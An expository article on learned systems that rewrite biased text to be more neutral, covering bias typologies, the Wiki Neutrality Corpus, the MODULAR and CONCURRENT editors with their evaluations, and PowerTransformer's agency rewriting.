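# Rewriting biased text with learned editors

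## What biased wording is and what a rewriting system must do

A learned editor is a language model that takes a biased sentence (the source sentence) and returns one that says the same thing with less bias (the rewrite). Researchers have tried learned editors on encyclopedia articles, news headlines, political speeches and film scripts.

*Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2019) gives the example headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician", in which its system changed "exposed" to "described". Linguists call "expose" a factive verb because it presupposes the truth of what follows it. The original headline therefore implies that McCain is unprincipled while seeming only to report that someone said so. With "described", it reports only that someone has called him unprincipled. Pryzant and colleagues call this neutralizing,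 which means rewriting a sentence to remove inappropriate subjectivity while keeping its meaning as close as possible to the original.

### Kinds of biased wording

The typology behind this work comes from *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013), which drew on corrections to Wikipedia. Wikipedia has a policy on impartial writing called neutral point of view (NPOV), and its volunteer editors often leave short comments explaining their changes. Recasens and colleagues collected edits whose comments cited the policy and sorted a sample of 100 by what the editor had removed.

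Researchers have found two broad classes of biased wording. In framing bias, the writer uses a loaded or one-sided word, such as "McMansions" instead of "homes". Epistemological bias is subtler and makes a statement seem more or less believable than it should, usually through what a verb presupposes or implies.

| Class and subtype | Edits in 100 | Source sentence | Human editor's version |
|---|---|---|---|
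| Framing: one-sided terms | 38 | Israeli forces *liberated* the eastern half of Jerusalem | Israeli forces *captured* the eastern half |
| Framing: intensifiers | 19 | the *fantastic* reproductions of Basquiat's work | the *accurate* reproductions |
| Epistemological: entailments | 25 | he *murdered* three policemen | he *killed* three policemen |
| Epistemological: assertive verbs | 11 | Kuypers *claimed* that the press favors liberals | Kuypers *stated* that it does |
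| Epistemological: hedges | 4 | a *possibly* higher standard of living | a higher standard of living |
| Epistemological: factive verbs | 3 | research *revealed* that the technique works | research *indicated* that it works |

The McCain headline belongs to the rarest subtype in the table, although a hundred edits is a small sample and the shares are rough.

Epistemological bias can make a claim seem either more or less settled than it is. One human editor replaced "pointed out" with "said" because the claim that followed was in dispute. Another changed an article to say that a man "points out", rather than merely states, that slavery was a horrible and cruel practice. Recasens and colleagues conclude that a factive verb is unbiased if reliable sources accept the claim after it, and biased if only one side does. So nobody can tell from the headline alone whether "exposed" is biased, because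 that depends on the evidence about McCain. Pryzant and colleagues accept this, and say a better system would need fact-checking.

Pryzant and colleagues also added a third class, demographic bias, for wording that presupposes something about a gender, race or other group. Their example is "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity", which presupposes that programmers are men. The human editor changed the opening to "Lead programmers often spend their careers". When they labeled 500 Wikipedia corrections by hand, 58% concerned framing, 25% epistemological bias and 12% demographic bias, and the rest were noise.

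Other systems change whether a text portrays people as passive or active. *POWERTRANSFORMER* (2020) gives the example of rewriting "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" as "Mey pursued her dream to be ...". The rewrite raises Mey's agency, the capacity to act on purpose and change one's surroundings. The method relies on connotation frames, which record what a verb implies about the people involved. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) applies the same idea to Wikipedia's accounts of wars. It contrasts "defeated", which implies power, with "survived", which suggests that the subject had little control.

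The first sentence about Mey is fine on its own, since some people do daydream. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) defines this bias as an unequal spread of agency across texts about different groups, such as when men are portrayed as assertive and women as submissive. The bias is therefore a property of a whole body of writing, and a system that processes one sentence at a time has to assume the imbalance exists because it can't observe it.

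Gendered word forms are the last target. Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *They, Them, Theirs*, turn "His dream is to be a fireman" into "Their dream is to be a firefighter". This target overlaps with demographic bias, and work on both replaces "mankind" with "humanity". But the child in the example may well be a boy, and then "his" presupposes nothing false. Sun and colleagues decline to call any form correct and ask only that a system be able to convert between them. They replace "chairman" with "chair", while Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021), in *NeuTral Rewriter*, prefer "chairperson".

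Newer typologies are much longer. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) sorts biased sentences in news writing into 38 types. The choice of definition also affects how biased people judge a text to be. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), 354 people rated news articles for "linguistic bias" on a six-point scale, each using one of three definitions. The same 300 articles averaged 3.77 when the term meant slanted word choice, 3.40 when it meant grammar that manipulates who seems to be acting, and 2.97 when it meant demeaning labels. The definition mattered more for large language models (LLMs), general-purpose text models that take instructions in plain words. The gap between the highest and lowest averages was 1.08 to 1.47 points for the four models tested, against roughly 0.8 for people. Even raters who shared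 a definition agreed little, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Calling a rewrite "less biased" therefore means little without specifying the kind of bias, since a rewrite can fix one kind and leave another unchanged.

### Why biased wording is not toxicity

Comment moderation tools look for something else. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. (The service, which scores comments for publishers and platforms, closes at the end of December 2026.) The definition concerns how a comment treats the people in the conversation, and each kind of bias above can pass it easily:

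- **Framing:** "liberated" is a perfectly courteous word that takes a side in a war.
- **Epistemological bias:** "exposed" can settle a dispute in the politest of articles.
- **Demographic bias:** the programmer's "his" insults nobody and leaves women out.
- **Portrayal:** the sentence about Mey daydreaming is, if anything, sympathetic.
- **Gendered forms:** "fireman" is a job title.

Detoxification is a related task that also requires a rewrite to keep the meaning. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a competition that limited the task to obscene or offensive words in sentences that also had some neutral content, and excluded sarcasm and coded hate speech. This is easier than rewriting biased text, because a swear word can usually be removed without losing much of the message, whereas words like "murdered" and "liberated" are part of what their sentences say.

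Tools built to detect toxicity also perform poorly on subtler material. In *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity* (2020), the original classifier caught 1% of veiled offenses, a category that includes condescension and unintended social bias, and further training raised this to at most 51%. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), toxicity classifiers rated comments prejudiced against disabled people 2.46 on average, while disabled people rated them 7.07. The LLMs in that study matched disabled raters on explicit prejudice but underrated implicit prejudice.

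### Two demands on one sentence

A neutralizing system has to produce a single sentence that is less biased than the source but means the same. Meeting only one of these requirements is trivial, since a system could preserve the meaning perfectly by copying its input or remove all the bias by returning a blank line.

One output from Pryzant and colleagues shows how removing bias can also remove facts. The source sentence held a man responsible for "the Lapa massacre". Users can direct the system to a particular word, and when the researchers directed it to "massacre", it wrote "the Lapa incident". The rewrite is more neutral because "massacre" condemns, but "massacre" also means that a number of people died by violence, and "incident" doesn't convey that. Rewrites commonly lose information this way when one word expresses both a judgment and a fact. "Killings" would have been a better compromise,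 though it still loses the sense of scale.

How strictly a system must meet the second demand, preserving meaning, depends on the target. *POWERTRANSFORMER* deliberately relaxes it, because a system that had to preserve meaning in full could only paraphrase "daydreamed", and Mey would still be daydreaming. It therefore lets the system change what happened, within limits. This is reasonable for a novelist revising a draft, but the same edit would be a fabrication in a news report.

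### The machine-learning terms

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In many rewriting systems, an encoder turns each token of the source sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning in that context. A decoder then writes the new sentence one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the tokens already written to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Given the McCain headline, a well-trained decoder should copy "John McCain" and then assign a high probability to "described" where the source has "exposed".

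A transformer is a neural network that computes each token's vector by weighing the tokens around it, so "exposed" gets different vectors in "exposed as a fraud" and "exposed to sunlight". BERT is a transformer encoder with no decoder. It is good at judging words in context, but a rewriting system needs another component to generate the text.

Training usually has two stages. Pre-training teaches a model about language in general from a large amount of ordinary text. BERT, for example, learned by guessing hidden words. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller collection suited to the job, such as biased sentences paired with less biased versions.

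An LLM can also rewrite biased text by following a prompt, a written instruction that accompanies the source sentence. The prompt printed in *Beyond Similarity* (2026) requires the model to bring a sentence closer to Wikipedia's NPOV policy with the smallest possible edit, without adding facts, sources or viewpoints, and to leave the sentence alone if any edit would need outside information. Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026), in *UnBias-Plus*, combine prompting with fine-tuning. They fine-tune two fairly small LLMs, then prompt them to list each biased phrase with its type, severity, an explanation and a replacement, followed by a full rewrite. They recommend that a person review the result, because different communities can read the same phrase differently.

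All of these systems change a text. A separate line of research, also called debiasing, changes the vectors inside a model. Typically, researchers look for a direction in the space of word vectors that tracks gender or another attribute, then remove that component so that the vectors for, say, occupations no longer lean toward men or women. This does not change text that has already been written, such as a newspaper headline. Pryzant and colleagues chose the word "neutralizing" to distinguish editing text from editing vectors. Vanmassenhove and colleagues suggest combining the two aims by rewriting the text that models learn from, in the hope that the resulting vectors will be less biased.

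### Where the methods came from

In addition to their typology, Recasens and colleagues proposed three steps for correcting biased language: find the biased phrase, identify the word responsible, and reword. They built a system only for the second step. This early detector used logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to score every word in a sentence on features such as whether the word or its neighbors appeared in published lists of factive verbs, hedges and subjective terms.

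On 230 test sentences, the 2013 detector's top guess was the word that the human editor had changed 34% of the time. The majority choice of crowdworkers was right 37% of the time, and Wikipedia's own list of words to avoid was right 10% of the time. One worker complained that some of the biases "seemed very slight if existent at all". In 2026, the smaller UnBias-Plus model covered 85% of the biased words in a sample of news text. That figure is not comparable with the earlier ones, since the 2013 detector had one guess per sentence and a coverage score carries no penalty for flagging too much.

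The rewording step draws most on style transfer, the task of changing a sentence's tone or sentiment while keeping its content. Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, noticed that a sentence's sentiment tends to depend on a few words. Their method makes "The chicken was delicious" negative as follows.

1. **Delete.** Remove the phrases that mark the original sentiment, here "delicious".
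2. **Retrieve.** Search the negative reviews for a sentence with similar remaining content, which is likely to offer "bland" and unlikely to offer "rude".
3. **Generate.** Have a neural network write a fluent sentence from the leftover words and the retrieved phrase.

The deletion step needs a rule for what counts as a marker. For a phrase $u$ and an attribute $v$ (say, negative), Li and colleagues compute

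$$s(u,v)=\frac{\mathrm{count}(u,D_v)+\lambda}{\sum_{v'\neq v}\mathrm{count}(u,D_{v'})+\lambda}$$

where $D_v$ is the set of sentences with that attribute and $\lambda$, which they set to 1, keeps rare phrases from producing wild ratios. A phrase that occurs 30 times in negative reviews and once in positive ones scores 31/2, or 15.5, just over the threshold of 15 that they used for Yelp reviews.

The method is attractive because it needs no paired examples. During training, the network is given the words left in a sentence once its sentiment markers are removed, along with slightly scrambled versions of those markers, and learns to rebuild the original. At test time, Li and colleagues give it markers of the opposite sentiment instead. Averaged over three datasets, human raters judged 34% of the outputs successful, compared with 12% for the best earlier system. Sentences written by people for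 the same purpose were successful 44% to 75% of the time.

Later bias editors kept the method of finding a few biased words and replacing them, but they could not keep the goal. Changing a delicious chicken to a bland one is a success in sentiment transfer, but in neutralizing it would be a false report. The right replacement for "exposed" is a verb that takes no side, not one with the opposite slant, and counting phrases typical of neutral text gives only a weak hint of which verb to use. Wikipedia's human editors had been making this choice for years, and had left both the original and edited versions on record.

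## Learning to edit from Wikipedia's neutrality corrections

Pryzant and colleagues turned those before-and-after versions into training data. Their Wiki Neutrality Corpus was the first large set of paired examples for biased language, and researchers were still building on it in 2026. They also introduced two systems that learn from the corpus. MODULAR estimates how likely each word is to be biased and passes the estimates to an editor, while CONCURRENT rewrites the source sentence directly.

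### From revision histories to sentence pairs

Like Recasens and colleagues, Pryzant and colleagues searched human editors' comments for mentions of NPOV. They collected 423,823 revisions made between 2004 and 2019. A comment that cites the policy is no guarantee that the edit removed biased wording, because people also fix typos and add citations while they're there. The researchers therefore discarded revisions that did any of the following:

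- changed more than one sentence
- changed very little (a character edit distance below four) or more than half of the words
- consisted mostly of proper nouns
- corrected spelling or grammar
- added references or links
- changed tables, punctuation or other non-literary parts of the page

The filters limit what a system can learn. One removes very small changes, measured by the number of letters inserted, deleted or substituted. Changing "claimed" to "stated" takes four such steps, just enough to pass, but changing "his" to "their" takes three, so a revision that made only that correction is discarded. This filter is presumably meant to catch typos, but it must also have removed some of the simplest gender corrections.

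As a side effect, the filter on references also excludes edits that dealt with a doubtful claim by adding a source. The corpus still includes edits that attribute a claim in words. In a description of a new downtown, for example, an editor changed "will bring back" to "which its promoters hope will bring back".

The researchers then matched each old sentence to its new version using BLEU, a score for how many word sequences two sentences share. They compared each old sentence with the new sentences in a sliding window of five and paired it with the one that scored highest. For example, "Most of the gameplay is pilfered from DDR" shares far more with "Most of the gameplay is based on DDR" than with any other sentence nearby, so those two become a pair. They then dropped the pairs whose sentences differed most in length.

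| Part of the corpus | Size | Average length in words | Average words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biased sentences with their corrected versions | 181,496 pairs | 28.2 | 4.05 |
| Pairs with one changed word | 55,503 pairs | 26.2 | 1 |
| Neutral sentences | 385,639 sentences | 22.6 | 0 |

The only evidence that the neutral sentences are neutral is that the human editor left them unchanged when correcting an adjacent sentence.

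If the researchers' hand-labeled sample is representative, the whole corpus contains roughly 105,000 pairs for framing bias, 45,000 for epistemological bias and 21,000 for demographic bias. The remaining 5.6%, or about 10,000 pairs, would be noise (edits unrelated to bias).

The true share of noise may be higher. In *WIKIBIAS*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) repeated the crawl with similar filters on a January 2021 copy of Wikipedia. In a first sample of 499 pairs, they judged about 13% of the source sentences to be unbiased. Trained annotators then marked 4,099 pairs word by word and found no biased edit in 699 of them, or 17%. Some of the gap between 5.6% and 17% probably arises because people differ on what counts as biased. Either way, such training data regularly includes neutral words labeled as biased.

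Most of the corrections come from experienced editors. Accounts less than a month old made 15% of the edits in the corpus, compared with 34% in a random sample of Wikipedia edits. But even experienced editors don't claim that each of their edits produces a neutral sentence. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mainly by staff of the foundation that hosts the site, describes neutrality as the cumulative effect of many edits by people who disagree. The corpus, however, treats the second version in every pair as neutral. It also mixes edits from 2004, when the rules on tone and sourcing were still being developed, with edits from 2019.

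Johnson and colleagues also point out that NPOV requires due weight as well as a neutral tone. Due weight means giving each viewpoint space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. An article written entirely in neutral language could still break the policy by spending ten paragraphs on a politician's critics and one on the politician's supporters. Sentence pairs can't teach a system to detect this kind of imbalance.

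For their experiments, Pryzant and colleagues narrowed the data further to pairs in which the human editor changed or deleted a single word of the source sentence, as Recasens and colleagues had done in 2013. The replacement could be longer than one word. They set aside 700 pairs for tuning and 1,000 for testing, which left 53,803 for training, about 29 times as many as the 2013 detector had. The restriction makes scoring simple, since each sentence has exactly one word to find. It also makes the task easier than real editing, and the researchers say one-word edits are probably among the simplest instances of bias.

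### MODULAR: a detector that steers an editor

The detector in MODULAR gives each word of the source sentence a probability $p_i$ of being biased:

$$z_i=k+\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{b}_i+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}$$

Here $\mathbf{b}_i$ is BERT's vector for word $i$ in context, and $\mathbf{e}_i$ holds clues like those Recasens and colleagues used, such as whether the word is on a list of factive verbs or hedges. The weights $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $k$, all learned in training, combine these vectors into a score $z_i$. The second formula maps this score to a value between 0 and 1, so 2.2 becomes 0.90 and −2.94 becomes 0.05.

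The detector also uses the article's topic, because neutrality corrections are most common in articles on history, politics, philosophy, sports and language, and least common in subjects like meteorology and landforms. The researchers put a topic marker in front of each sentence so that BERT can use it along with the words.

A program labeled the training words automatically by comparing the two versions of each sentence. It assigned a 1 to every word that the human editor had changed or removed, and a 0 to the rest. For each word, the detector's penalty was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right label. For example, if the editor changed "exposed" and the detector gives the label 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11. If the probability is 0.05, the penalty is 3.0.

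The editor is built from LSTMs, an older kind of network than the transformer, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running memory of the words so far. One LSTM reads the source sentence forward and another reads it backward, so each word gets a vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ that reflects the words on both sides of it. A third writes the rewrite word by word, using attention to give the most weight to the source words that matter most for choosing the next word.

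Pryzant and colleagues borrowed two additions from research on text summarization. The first lets the editor copy words from the source sentence. The probability of each next word combines the editor's probabilities over its vocabulary with its attention to the source words, so it can copy a rare name directly. This suits neutralizing, where nearly every word should stay. The second addition, called coverage, discourages repetition by penalizing the editor for attending repeatedly to the same source words.

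Before training the editor on any biased text, the researchers trained it on the 385,639 neutral sentences. They moved each word up to three places, dropped a quarter of the words at random (five or six in an average sentence), and trained the editor to restore the original. This exercise, known as denoising, teaches the editor how a Wikipedia sentence normally reads. Because it needs no paired examples, it could use about seven times as many sentences as the main training.

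At this point the detector and the editor are separate models. Pryzant and colleagues connected them with what they call a join embedding, a single learned vector $\mathbf{v}$ that the system adds to every word's vector in proportion to the detector's suspicion:

$$\mathbf{h}'_i=\mathbf{h}_i+p_i\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

The real vectors had 512 numbers each, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose $\mathbf{v}=(1.0,\,-0.5,\,0.2)$ and the detector gives "exposed" a probability of 0.9 and "McCain" 0.05.

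| Word | $\mathbf{h}$ | $p$ | $p\cdot\mathbf{v}$ | $\mathbf{h}'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exposed | (0.4, −0.2, 0.7) | 0.9 | (0.9, −0.45, 0.18) | (1.3, −0.65, 0.88) |
| McCain | (0.1, 0.6, −0.3) | 0.05 | (0.05, −0.025, 0.01) | (0.15, 0.575, −0.29) |

The push is 18 times as strong at 0.9 as at 0.05, so the vector for "exposed" has moved far and the vector for "McCain" has barely moved. During joint training, the editor learns to replace words whose vectors have shifted far in the direction of $\mathbf{v}$ and to copy the others. Because $\mathbf{v}$ is the same for every word, the editor has to infer the replacement from $\mathbf{h}$ and the rest of the sentence.

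The method of Li and colleagues removes the marked words before passing the sentence to the editor, whereas MODULAR leaves "exposed" in place and adds a flag whose strength depends on $p_i$. During training, the error from a wrong rewrite can flow back through the multiplication by $p_i$ and correct the detector as well as the editor, which a hard yes-or-no decision would prevent.

The last piece is the loss, the quantity that joint training tries to make small:

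$$\text{loss}=c-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\log q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that the system gave to word $i$ of the $m$-word reference edit, given the source sentence and the preceding words of the edit. The loss grows as this probability falls. The term $c$ is the coverage penalty. The weight $\lambda_i$ is 1.3 if the word does not occur in the source sentence and 1 if it does. Without such a correction, a system can do quite well on this loss by copying everything. In "John McCain described as an unprincipled politician", only "described" is new among the seven words, so its share of the total weight rises from 14% to 18%.

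The rule is a little crude. When a human editor changed "Jewish forces overcome Arab militants" to "Jewish forces overcome Arab forces", the replacement got no extra weight, because "forces" was already in the sentence. An edit that only deletes a word gets none either.

### CONCURRENT: one step, no list of suspects

CONCURRENT drops the separate detector and uses BERT as the encoder. The same kind of LSTM decoder, with copying and coverage, generates the rewritten sentence from BERT's vectors. Pryzant and colleagues trained it with the same denoising task and weighted loss.

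CONCURRENT is simpler to train and run, and information from BERT reaches the decoder directly instead of through one probability per word. But because CONCURRENT never produces those probabilities, a user who sees it change the wrong word can't check which words it identified as likely to be biased or direct it to a different one.

### How often the systems matched the human editor

The main automatic measure was exact-match accuracy, the share of test sentences whose rewrite matched the reference edit word for word. All figures in the table come from the original 2019 experiments.

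| System | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Source sentence copied unchanged | 0% |
| Style transfer by back-translation | 9.92% |
| Li and colleagues' delete-and-retrieve method | 14.50% |
| Transformer built for translation | 24.34% |
| Detector alone, always deleting its top word | 38.19% |
| Editor alone | 24.01% |
| Editor with extra weight on new words | 24.10% |
| The same, with denoising practice | 34.76% |
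| The same, with detector and join embedding (MODULAR) | 45.80% |
| Weighted loss and denoising, with BERT as encoder (CONCURRENT) | 44.87% |

The difference between MODULAR and CONCURRENT is not statistically significant. Most of the improvement over the plain editor came from the denoising practice, which added nearly 11 points, and from the detector, which added another 11. The extra weight on new words added only a tenth of a point to exact matches and about one point to BLEU.

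In the deletion row, a program that only deletes the word most likely to be biased reproduced the human editor's sentence 38% of the time. At least 38% of the test edits must therefore have been plain deletions, and learning to choose better words added less than eight points. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025), which rebuilt the corpus and extended it to Portuguese and Vietnamese, also found that human editors cut more than they add, with the average English correction deleting 14% of the words and adding 7%.

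Pryzant and colleagues also tested a version without the join embedding. They froze the detector and attached its internal vectors to the editor's, a more conventional way of combining two models. Exact matches fell eight points to 37.57%, slightly below plain deletion. This probably supports the join embedding, as they claim, but freezing the detector also kept it from learning from the editor's mistakes, which may explain some of the loss.

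Exact matches are also much harder to achieve when edits are longer. Zhong and colleagues ran the published version of MODULAR on corrections of any length, and it matched 13.76% of them. The best system they trained themselves, on multi-word edits, reached only 17.84%. Much of the drop from 45.80% must therefore come from the number of ways to phrase a longer correction, although the raters in that study also found MODULAR's rewrites less effective at removing bias than those of most of the newer systems.

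More recent tests of editors trained on the corpus use other measures. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) presents a tool that generates news articles and then neutralizes them with BART or T5, two pre-trained transformers that read and write text. On held-out Wikipedia pairs and a small set of news sentences, the biased-sentence score from a separate classifier fell by 84.7% with BART, 82.1% with T5, and 91.5% when an LLM edited the sentences that BART had not changed enough.

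Those percentages are much higher than 45.80%, but the figures aren't comparable, because a rewrite can satisfy a classifier and still differ from what a human editor would write, or lose a fact. Ghosh and colleagues also report very high word overlap with the reference edits, around 0.96 out of 1. But when the source sentence and the reference edit are already nearly identical, a system that changed nothing would also score well on overlap.

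The newest result on harder material comes from *Beyond Similarity*, which in May 2026 tested LLMs that had not been trained on the corpus. DeepSeek-V4 rewrote 107 sentences from the noticeboard where Wikipedia's editors argue about neutrality. According to an LLM judge, it fixed 33% of the violations when given no rules from the policy, and 68% when given only the rules that applied to each sentence.

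### Finding the biased word

A learned editor has to locate biased wording before it can change it. Pryzant and colleagues tested this step separately, again using the 2013 procedure. Each detector selected one word per sentence, and the selection counted as correct if the human editor had changed that word.

| Detector | Correct word |
|---|---|
| Linguistic clues only | 39.5% |
| Crowdworkers | 54.3% |
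| The words themselves, without BERT | 58.4% |
| The words plus linguistic clues, as in 2013 | 61.7% |
| BERT alone | 74.4% |
| BERT plus linguistic clues | 75.2% |
| BERT plus linguistic clues and topic (MODULAR's detector) | 75.9% |

The approach of Recasens and colleagues found the right word 34% of the time in 2013 and 61.7% of the time here. The test sentences were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the obvious explanation for the increase is a training set 29 times as large. BERT then added about 13 points. The hand-built clues and the topic marker, which took the most linguistic expertise to design, together added 1.5 points, and neither gain was statistically significant.

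The table's scores, 75.9% for the detector and 54.3% for crowdworkers, measure agreement with one Wikipedia editor's choice, so they don't show that the detector recognizes bias better than people do. A crowdworker who picks a different loaded word in the same sentence is marked wrong, and so is one who reasonably thinks that nothing in the sentence is biased. The detector also had 53,803 examples of these editors' habits to learn from, while the crowdworkers had at best a definition and a few examples.

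The 2013 results suggest that ordinary readers often disagree about which word in a sentence is biased. Any two workers chose the same word in 41% of cases. Individual workers were right only 30% of the time, while the majority choice was right 37% of the time. With three guesses per sentence, the workers and the system both reached 59%. Recasens and colleagues therefore suggested that a tool should highlight up to three words and let a person decide.

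MODULAR was also trained and tested only on sentences that a human editor had corrected, so it never had to decide whether a sentence needed editing, as it would in real use. That decision is hard. Zhong and colleagues' best classifier was right 73% of the time on a test set where always answering "neutral" would have been right 60% of the time. On the English paragraphs that Quaremba and colleagues collected, the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. In *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024), the best LLM setup reached 64% accuracy on sentences from the corpus, where chance was 50%.

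### Headlines, books and speeches

Measuring exact matches requires a reference edit, which text outside Wikipedia usually lacks. For such text, Pryzant and colleagues had crowdworkers compare each source sentence with its rewrite without knowing which was which. The workers rated bias and fluency from −2 to 2. A negative bias score meant that the rewrite was less biased, while a negative fluency score meant that it read worse. They rated the difference in meaning from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

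On Wikipedia sentences, MODULAR scored −0.467 for bias and CONCURRENT −0.423, compared with −0.551 for the human editors' versions. The human versions also changed the meaning most, at 1.128, followed by MODULAR at 0.996 and CONCURRENT at 0.758. By these ratings, the systems achieved most of the human editors' effect on bias while changing the meaning somewhat less, but the averages are so small relative to the scale that they support only rough comparisons.

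The researchers then ran both systems, without further training, on partisan books and magazine articles, headlines from news outlets that a media-rating site had classed as biased, and Donald Trump's campaign speeches.

| Text | System | Bias | Meaning change | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan books | MODULAR | −0.509 | 0.882 | −0.041 |
| Partisan books | CONCURRENT | −0.184 (not significant) | 0.501 | −0.001 |
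| News headlines | MODULAR | −0.511 | 1.169 | −0.460 |
| News headlines | CONCURRENT | −0.393 | 0.752 | −0.141 |
| Speeches | MODULAR | −0.563 | 1.052 | −0.353 |
| Speeches | CONCURRENT | −0.127 (not significant) | 0.757 | −0.117 |

MODULAR reduced bias by about as much as it had on Wikipedia, but its headlines and speeches read noticeably worse than the originals. CONCURRENT preserved meaning and fluency better, but it had no clear effect on bias outside the headlines. It is therefore hard to say which system is better overall, because one that leaves more of a sentence alone will tend to preserve both its meaning and its slant.

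The sample outputs vary in quality. In a headline containing "Zuckerberg claims Facebook can", MODULAR changed "claims" to "stated" and CONCURRENT changed it to "says", both sensible edits. In a speech that praised "amazing Americans like" someone, MODULAR deleted "amazing", while CONCURRENT changed it to "some", which is almost dismissive. In a sentence from the partisan books, "Activists have filed a lawsuit" became "Critics have filed a lawsuit". It's hard to see what that achieves, since many activists use the word for themselves and "critics" adds the claim that they oppose something, which the original left open.

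### What the errors looked like

Pryzant and colleagues drew 50 errors at random from the Wikipedia test and sorted them by hand. They counted any rewrite that differed from the reference edit as an error.

| Type of error | Share of errors | Still a valid neutralization | Source wording | System | Human editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 38% | 0% | accounts were *upgraded* to outlook.com | *upgraded* | *changed* |
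| A different change | 42% | 80% | his *exploitation* of leased labor | his *actions* of leased labor | his *use* of leased labor |
| Broken language | 12% | 0% | one thing that *proves* terrorism is still here | *may may* | *may prove* |
| Noise in the data | 8% | 87% | the Battle of *Bassorah* | *Bassorah* | *the Camel* |

The largest group consists of rewrites that differed from the human editor's, and four in five of those had still removed the bias. The noise cases are mostly harmless too, since leaving a battle's name unchanged is not a mistake. Together, these acceptable outputs make up about 41% of the "errors". If the same share holds for all of MODULAR's misses, its real success rate on one-word edits was nearer 68% than 45.80%. This estimate is rough because it relies on the researchers' judgments of their own systems and on only 50 cases, which alone leaves a range of about 60%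 to 75%.

The systems still had particular trouble when the right edit was to replace a factive or assertive verb, such as "exposed" or "claimed". They also tended to delete words they should have replaced. A sentence about a knockout win still works without "magnificent", but deleting a main verb leaves a fragment like "Zuckerberg Facebook can". The editor has to find another verb that reports the same act with a different commitment to its truth, and the corpus has fewer examples of that than of deleted adjectives.

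Still, the detector took account of a word's context. In the sentence about the knockout, which also described the boxer's "dominant performance", MODULAR removed "magnificent" but kept "dominant". In a sentence about Jewish history and "other dominant peoples, religions and cultures", it removed "dominant". The human editors made the same choice both times.

### Letting the user pick the word

Because MODULAR's editor acts on whatever probabilities it receives, a person can supply them in place of the detector. To have one word reworded, the user gives it a high probability and the others low ones, which the join embedding passes to the editor. The researchers used this method to change the Lapa "massacre" to an "incident". When they instead selected "assassination" in the same sentence's phrase "the assassination of Carlos Marighella", the system replaced it with "killing" and left "massacre"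 unchanged.

"Killing" is a good edit because it still conveys that someone died but removes the political connotation. The design doesn't prevent a worse edit, such as "incident", because the user's choice only gives the editor a stronger push along $\mathbf{v}$, which marks the word for change without specifying what to keep.

Other selections produced broken sentences, so users who choose which word to edit still have to check the result. In "the term has often been misapplied to those who are merely clean-cut", the system could remove "merely" cleanly, but when the researchers selected "misapplied", it wrote that the term "has often been shown to those" people. When they selected "scandal" in a headline about Paul Ryan looking for a new focus "amid Russia scandal", the edited headline ended with "amid Russia".

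Wikipedia's own tool, Tone Check, leaves the rewording to people. According to Wikipedia's page *Edit check/Tone Check*, it uses a BERT model to find promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective language in text that someone is about to publish. It then prompts the writer to revise the passage, according to the project's task description, *Tone Check*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' public task tracker. The developers have turned the tool on by default at a group of partner wikis, but Phabricator still lists the task of extending it to all wikis as open.

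## Changing how people are portrayed without paired examples

Wikipedia archives its neutrality edits, but there is no similar archive of corrected portrayals. A system meant to make a passive character more active therefore has no before-and-after versions to learn from and needs another guide to what counts as passive. *POWERTRANSFORMER* uses a list of verbs sorted by how active they make a person seem. *Detect and Perturb* (He, Majumder and McAuley, 2021) instead uses a classifier that predicts a person's gender or nationality from the text, and steers each rewrite toward wording that makes the prediction uncertain.

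### The agency lexicon

The verb list comes from Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017), in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*. They showed crowdworkers about 2,000 verbs in frames such as "X rescued Y", using placeholders so that gender could not affect the answers. The workers judged whether each verb implied that X was powerful, decisive and able to push their own story forward. "Pursue", "assess" and "determine" mark a person as active, while "daydream", "accept" and "experience" mark them as passive.

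Three people labeled each verb as high, moderate or low in agency. Any two of them chose the same label only 51% of the time, but they rarely chose opposite labels. Agreement rises to 94% if "moderate" counts as matching either high or low. They labeled 78% of the verbs high and 11% low, so the list has only a little over 200 low-agency verbs.

Each verb on the list has one label, whatever sentence it appears in. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) applied the list to news text and found that it worked well for low agency but sometimes attributed agency to people who lacked it. In one article, homosexual relationships were the subject of the high-agency verb "violate", so the method counted gay people as having high agency.

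Sap and colleagues also labeled verbs for power, meaning whether the subject has authority over the object or the reverse. Despite its name, PowerTransformer changes only agency.

### How PowerTransformer rewrites a sentence

Take "Darla wanted a soft drink", which the lexicon classes as low in agency. To raise it, the system does the following:

1. It replaces the verbs that mark the sentence's agency level with a blank, leaving "Darla [blank] a soft drink".
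2. It adds a token for the target agency, which can be positive, neutral or negative.
3. A GPT model, an early transformer with 117 million parameters, writes a complete sentence from the blanked version and the token.
4. At every word, the system raises the scores of verbs that have the target agency.

The result was "Darla ordered a soft drink".

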